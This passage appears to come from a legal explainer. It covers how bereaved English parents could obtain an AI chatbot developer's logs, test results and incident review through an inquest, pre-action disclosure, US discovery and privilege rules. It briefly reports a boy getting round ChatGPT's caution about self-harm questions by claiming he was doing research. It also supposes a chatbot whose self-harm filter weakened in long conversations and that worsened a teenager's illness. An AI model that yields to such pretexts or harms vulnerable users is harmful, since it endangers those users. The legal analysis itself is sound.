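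If Owen were alive, he could request his personal data from the developer free of charge, and it would normally have a month to reply. That right ended when he died. His mother can ask for information about herself, which might include a passage in which Owen described her, but not for the rest of his conversations. The Access to Health Records Act 1990 allows a dead patient's personal representative, or anyone with a claim arising from the death, to apply to see the patient's medical records, but no similar Act covers chatbot logs.

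Access may therefore depend on whether the parents know a password. In Leo Barber's case, the police could examine his online activity only because his parents supplied his likely usernames and passwords. Owen's parents should ask the developer before logging in to his account, because the developer's terms may forbid it and using the account could alter the record.

### What a coroner can obtain

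A coroner will investigate Owen's death and can require people to produce evidence. Because he was under 18, the coroner may also be able to use the Online Safety Act. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guidance No.46* (2025) explains the procedure. The coroner can ask Ofcom, the communications regulator, to send a data preservation notice to any regulated service the child may have used. The service must then keep the child's data for a year, and Ofcom can extend this by up to six months at a time. To see the data, the coroner can ask the company directly or send Ofcom a formal notice, which lets Ofcom demand it from the company.

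Under the guidance, coroners should act early because some companies delete data very quickly. The family doesn't have to be certain which services the child used.

Coroners now use the preservation power often. According to Ofcom's *Section 101 requests and section 163 of the Online Safety Act* (2026), they made 26 preservation requests in the last three months of 2025 and 93 in the first five months of 2026. Requests to hand over information are much rarer, with 13 between April 2024 and May 2026. Ofcom reports that services responded in every case.

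The Barber inquest suggests that those figures are too encouraging. Gritt sent Ofcom a notice seeking Google's records, but Google supplied nothing. In its reply to his report, Google (2025) said that its American parent controlled the data and that the Stored Communications Act, a US law, prohibited it from handing over stored content. Google had told Ofcom that it could not have complied with a formal notice "if one had been issued". If Ofcom never issued Google a notice, that could explain why Ofcom's figures show no refusal.

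Owen's developer might make the same objection, but it would be weaker for a chatbot, because a Californian judge ruled in the Tumbler Ridge case that OpenAI had not shown that this Act applied to ChatGPT. Google also told the coroner that relatives or estate administrators can apply for an American court order, and that Google provides a template.

The Online Safety Act may also not cover a chatbot that answers only from its training. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* says the Act covers services where users share content with each other, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography, so a chatbot that searches the web may be covered. The child-death powers would not have applied to any service if Owen had been 18.

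Parliament has tried to make preservation automatic. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will require a senior coroner to notify Ofcom within five working days of learning of the death of a child aged 5 to 17, unless there is no duty to investigate or the child's online activity is irrelevant. The first preservation period will fall from a year to six months. Most of these changes were not yet in force in July 2026. They followed a campaign by Ellen Roome, whose 14-year-old son Jools died in 2022. Doughty Street Chambers' *Social media user data and inquest practice after Jools' Law* (2026) reports that his inquest lasted less than half an hour. TikTok had refused to give police data without a court order, which the officer could not get. The High Court ordered a fresh inquest in July 2026, partly because the inquiry into his social media use had been inadequate.

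At least one English coroner has already considered a teenager's ChatGPT conversations. The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, said that ChatGPT showed some concern about the boy's questions but that this "certainly doesn't stop the conversation" (Patient Safety Learning, 2026, a charity's summary of a Guardian report). The boy had got round its caution by saying he was asking for research.

The Hartleys could get records through an inquest without making a disclosure application, and their lawyer could question any witness the coroner calls. The inquest cannot decide whether the developer is liable to them.

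### Asking for documents before suing

The Hartleys' next step is a letter of claim. Under the Pre-Action Protocol for Personal Injury Claims, a defendant who denies liability should reply with the documents a court would be likely to order it to disclose. The defendant normally has three months to investigate, or up to six if it is abroad. If the developer sends Owen's logs and its test results at this stage, the family may not need a court order to get them.

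If it refuses, they can apply under rule 31.16 for disclosure before the claim starts. The leading case is Black v Sumitomo (2001), in which the Court of Appeal refused a claimant's request for documents about alleged manipulation of the copper market. Lord Justice Rix treated the rule's minimum conditions as easy to meet, which leaves most cases to the judge's discretion. The judge considers how clear the issues are and how specific the request is. Rix contrasted an injured person's request for medical records, which a court should readily grant, with a broad request in a speculative commercial claim.

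Owen's conversations resemble medical records. They concern one person, cost little to export and would help a psychiatrist decide whether there is a claim. A judge would probably order their disclosure, along with that of the filter scores. A request for the safety team's emails before the claim had started would be much more like the request in Black, and would probably fail.

Even an applicant who succeeds usually has to pay the other side's costs of the application and of producing the documents, although a judge can decide otherwise if the other side resisted unreasonably. The costs protection that injury claimants normally have does not cover these applications. If the developer's lawyers charged £18,000 to oppose one, the Hartleys could owe more than the bereavement award. They should therefore ask only for the logs and offer in writing to pay a reasonable export fee.

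Other organisations may hold useful records. Suppose a company in Manchester reviewed conversations that the developer's filter had flagged. Once the claim had started, the Hartleys could seek the company's notes on Owen's account through disclosure from non-parties under rule 31.17. A request for notes on one account over seven months should meet the rule's tests of relevance and necessity.

A Norwich Pharmacal order would help Owen's parents only if they did not know whom to sue. It can require a person who has become mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer. The order is named after a 1974 case in which a drug company obtained importers' names from the customs authorities. If Owen had been talking to a character that an anonymous user had designed on the developer's platform, his parents could seek that user's identity. Since October 2022 the court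 rules have expressly allowed claimants to serve this kind of application abroad.

### Bringing a Californian company to an English court

The Hartleys would normally need a judge's permission to serve the claim in California. They would have to show that there is a serious issue to be tried, that they have a good arguable case that the claim fits one of the categories in the rules, and that England is clearly the right place for it. One category covers harm suffered in England. Owen lived, used the chatbot and died in Sheffield, and his doctors, teachers and friends are there. The developer would point out that its engineers and records are in California, but English judges routinely deal with foreign documents.

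The developer's terms might require users to sue in California. That would be a weak objection, because a consumer living in England can generally sue in the English courts over a consumer contract whatever the terms say, and Owen was under 18 when he accepted them. How the consumer rule applies to his parents' own claim for bereavement is less certain. A dispute over jurisdiction could take a year, and disclosure would normally wait until the court had settled it.

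English law would probably govern liability because the harm happened in England, and English procedure would govern disclosure. A disclosure order would be harder to enforce, because a Californian court may recognise an English judgment for money but would not ordinarily enforce an English order to search a database. The English judge's main power over a developer that disobeys is to strike out its defence, which could lead to a money judgment. A company with customers and an office in London would probably comply long before then.

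The parents could sue in California instead, as the Canadian and Chinese families did. They could then question the developer's staff before trial and would not usually have to pay its lawyers if they lost. But they would have to litigate 5,000 miles from home, and the developer might argue that the case should be heard in England because the death happened there.

Claimants can also get some American evidence for an English claim. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1782, a federal court can order a person who lives or is found in its district to give sworn testimony or produce documents for use in a foreign court. In Intel v AMD (2004), the US Supreme Court held that the foreign case need not have begun if it is within reasonable contemplation. The judge considers whether the person asked for evidence is a party to the foreign case, whether the foreign court would welcome the help, whether the applicant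 is trying to get around foreign restrictions on gathering evidence, and whether the request is too intrusive.

These considerations count against using § 1782 to get documents from the developer itself, because it would be a party to the English case and the judge there could order disclosure. An American judge might also suspect the Hartleys of trying to avoid the limits in Black. The request would be much stronger against a former safety researcher who lives in Oakland and tested version 8, because an English court cannot compel her to testify. A half-day interview could reveal conversations that nobody wrote down.

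English judges do not generally object when a party seeks documents from non-parties through an American court. In South Carolina Insurance v Assurantie (1987), the House of Lords refused to stop a party from doing so. A judge can still intervene if the process becomes oppressive, for instance if it forces a witness who will attend the English trial to answer the same questions twice. The main obstacle is money, since an opposed application might easily cost £50,000 in American legal fees.

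### A search with assumed numbers

Suppose that at the first case management conference, the Hartleys ask the developer to search eight people's email and messages from the 12 months before Owen's death. The eight are the head of safety, the two managers who ran the self-harm tests, the release managers for versions 7 and 8, the product manager for teenage users, the head of the review team and the executive who approved both releases.

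Together, those people have 360,000 emails and messages. Removing duplicates and applying search terms, including the staff's code names for self-harm, leaves 30,000. The developer's lawyers read a random sample of 1,500 and find 90 relevant documents, or 6%. That suggests about 1,800 relevant documents among the 30,000, with a likely range of 1,440 to 2,160.

Software then ranks the 30,000 by likely relevance. The lawyers read the top 7,000 and find 1,600 relevant documents. To estimate how many they have missed, they read 1,000 of the remaining 23,000 and find eight more. At that rate the 23,000 would contain about 184 relevant documents, so the search has found roughly 90% of the total.

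The cost of this search might be:

- **First reading:** 9,500 documents at 50 an hour and £120 an hour, or £22,800
- **Checking for privilege and other people's private information:** 1,600 documents at 20 an hour and £300 an hour, or £24,000
- **Collecting and storing the data:** £25,000
- **Supervision by senior lawyers:** 60 hours at £450, or £27,000

The total is £98,800, or about £62 for each relevant document. That is well within the range that practitioners reported in the 2026 disclosure survey. It could rise quickly if the developer's systems were hard to search, or fall if software did more of the first reading.

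The likely damages are much smaller. The law fixes the bereavement award at £15,120 for deaths since May 2020, and parents can claim it only for an unmarried child under 18. If the claim also recovers £5,000 for the funeral and £10,000 for the months in which the chatbot made Owen's illness worse, the total is £30,120. His parents did not depend on his income, so they have no large claim for lost support.

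A claim over a different death could be worth far more. If a 40-year-old father had provided £20,000 a year to his family, and the court allowed 20 years of that support, this part of the claim alone would be worth £400,000. The developer's records and the cost of searching them would be the same.

### Would proportionality defeat the request?

The Hartleys should not ask for the £98,800 search first. A judge could approve the work in stages:

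| Stage | What the developer searches | Assumed cost | Cost as a share of the £30,120 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owen's account, the self-harm test results, the release approvals and the register of earlier reports | £10,000 | 33% |
| 2 | Messages and email of three of the eight people for the two months before each release | £29,000 | 96% |
| 3 | All eight people for the full 12 months | £98,800 | 328% |

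The developer would have substantial objections to stage 3. It would argue that no sensible litigant spends £98,800 looking for evidence in a £30,120 claim. It could add that its safety staff would lose weeks to the work, that a civil court is not a public inquiry, and that many of the documents would describe other vulnerable users.

They are weaker against the first two stages. The search factors in rule 31.7 include the significance of the documents and the complexity of the case, but not the amount of money at stake. The court considers that amount under its general duty to deal with cases at proportionate cost, which also requires the judge to consider the importance of the case and each side's financial position. Here, a child has died, the developer holds nearly all the evidence, and other teenagers may be using the same system. The first two stages would cost a developer earning £10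 billion a year about two minutes' revenue.

A judge would probably order stage 1, perhaps together with stage 2, and leave stage 3 until the results were available. If the tests showed that version 8 handled long conversations safely and nobody had raised concerns, the search should stop there. If the three people's messages showed that the release manager had overruled a warning, the search could reasonably extend to what the executive knew. A confidentiality ring could protect the filter's rules and the test questions throughout.

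An injury or death claim worth less than £50,000 must start in the County Court, and a claim of £30,120 would ordinarily go to a track with fixed legal costs and a trial of no more than three days. The Hartleys should ask for the multi-track, which is for complex cases, and for a transfer to the High Court. They would have a good argument because the defendant is foreign, the case involves experts and the issues matter to other people.

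### The developer's incident review

The most revealing document may be one the developer wrote after Owen died. Suppose the police contact the company on 12 March, and two days later its engineers begin an incident review. They find the self-harm filter became less reliable in long conversations and recommend a fix. Their report is marked "Privileged: prepared for legal counsel" and is sent to the lawyers, the product team and the board.

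Waugh v British Railways Board (1980) suggests that the developer would have to disclose an internal report on the death unless the report's dominant purpose was to prepare for litigation. In Waugh, a railwayman died in a collision, and his widow asked for the Board's internal report. The report stated that it was for the Board's solicitor, but the Board also wanted it to prevent further accidents. The House of Lords ordered the Board to disclose the report because preparing for litigation was only as important as preventing accidents, and not the dominant purpose.

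The wording on the cover of the developer's review would therefore settle very little. A judge would ask why the company commissioned the review, who received it, and whether the company would have written one even if nobody was likely to sue. If company policy required a safety review after every reported death, the developer would struggle to show that litigation was the review's main purpose.

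The developer might argue instead that the review was a confidential request for legal advice, which is covered by a separate kind of privilege that does not depend on expected litigation. But under Three Rivers (No 5) (2003), only the employees authorised to seek and receive the lawyers' advice count as the client. Engineers who only supplied information would probably fall outside that group. An English judge would apply English privilege rules even to a report written in California.

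Whether later evaluations are privileged depends largely on their purpose. If the engineers retested version 8 in April to see whether their fix worked, the results would probably be open to disclosure. If the developer's solicitors hired an expert in June to test Owen's conversations for the defence, those results would almost certainly be privileged unless the developer chose to rely on them. Test results and logs that existed before his death do not become privileged just because someone later sends them to a lawyer.

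If the preservation letter threatens a claim before the developer's review begins, the developer can argue more plausibly that it investigated to defend itself and that the review is privileged. In SFO v ENRC (2018), the Court of Appeal accepted that a company's internal investigation was privileged because its dominant purpose was to resist or avoid a prosecution. The Hartleys should still send the letter, because they probably need the logs to prove their case but may not need the review. They could ask only for preservation and leave the allegations for later.

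Developers can reasonably worry that engineers may write less candidly under the Waugh rule if a claimant will read their conclusions. But developers can still get legal advice safely by keeping the lawyers' assessment of liability in a separate document from the factual safety review written for the engineers.

### Who pays

If the Hartleys lost at trial, they would not usually have to pay the developer's costs. In injury and death claims, a defendant can normally recover its costs only out of any damages and costs the court has awarded to the claimant. The Hartleys could lose this protection if they had been fundamentally dishonest or if the court struck out the claim as hopeless or abusive.

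The Hartleys' own costs are the larger problem. In this example, solicitors, a barrister, a psychiatrist and an AI expert would cost them £280,000 up to the end of a trial. On the multi-track, each side files a budget, and the judge approves an amount for each phase, including disclosure. If the Hartleys won, the developer would ordinarily pay their reasonable costs up to those amounts. But a judge can reduce costs that are out of proportion to the case, even if the work was necessary. The budget would not stop the developer spending more on its own lawyers.

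A solicitor could take the case on a no-win, no-fee basis. The extra fee for winning is capped at a quarter of certain damages, so here it would be less than £8,000. Few firms would risk £280,000 of work for that unless they expected more claims to follow. Legal aid does not usually cover negligence claims over a death, though exceptional funding is possible.

Commercial litigation funding would not suit the Hartleys either, because their claim is too small. A funder that invested £280,000 and wanted three times its money back would need £840,000 from a claim worth £30,120. Many funders now ask for a multiple of their investment, which the Court of Appeal approved in 2025 in a group of cases including Sony v Neill. In PACCAR (2023), the Supreme Court had held that agreements giving funders a percentage of the damages are unenforceable unless they meet strict rules, which most did not. In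 December 2025 the government promised legislation to reverse PACCAR for future agreements.

Families could make the claim affordable by sharing the search. If 40 families had claims about the same two versions, the full £98,800 search would cost £2,470 per family, and the objection to stage 3 would mostly no longer apply. A charity might also pay for a single test case.

The developer could still prevent disclosure by paying. Before the search began, it could offer the Hartleys the full £30,120 and their costs to date. If they refused and won no more than that at trial, they would normally have to pay the developer's costs from the date the offer expired. The developer could deduct those costs from their damages and any costs it owed them, which could leave them with nothing even though they had won. They could ask for the test results and the incident review as a condition of settling,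 but the developer would not have to agree.
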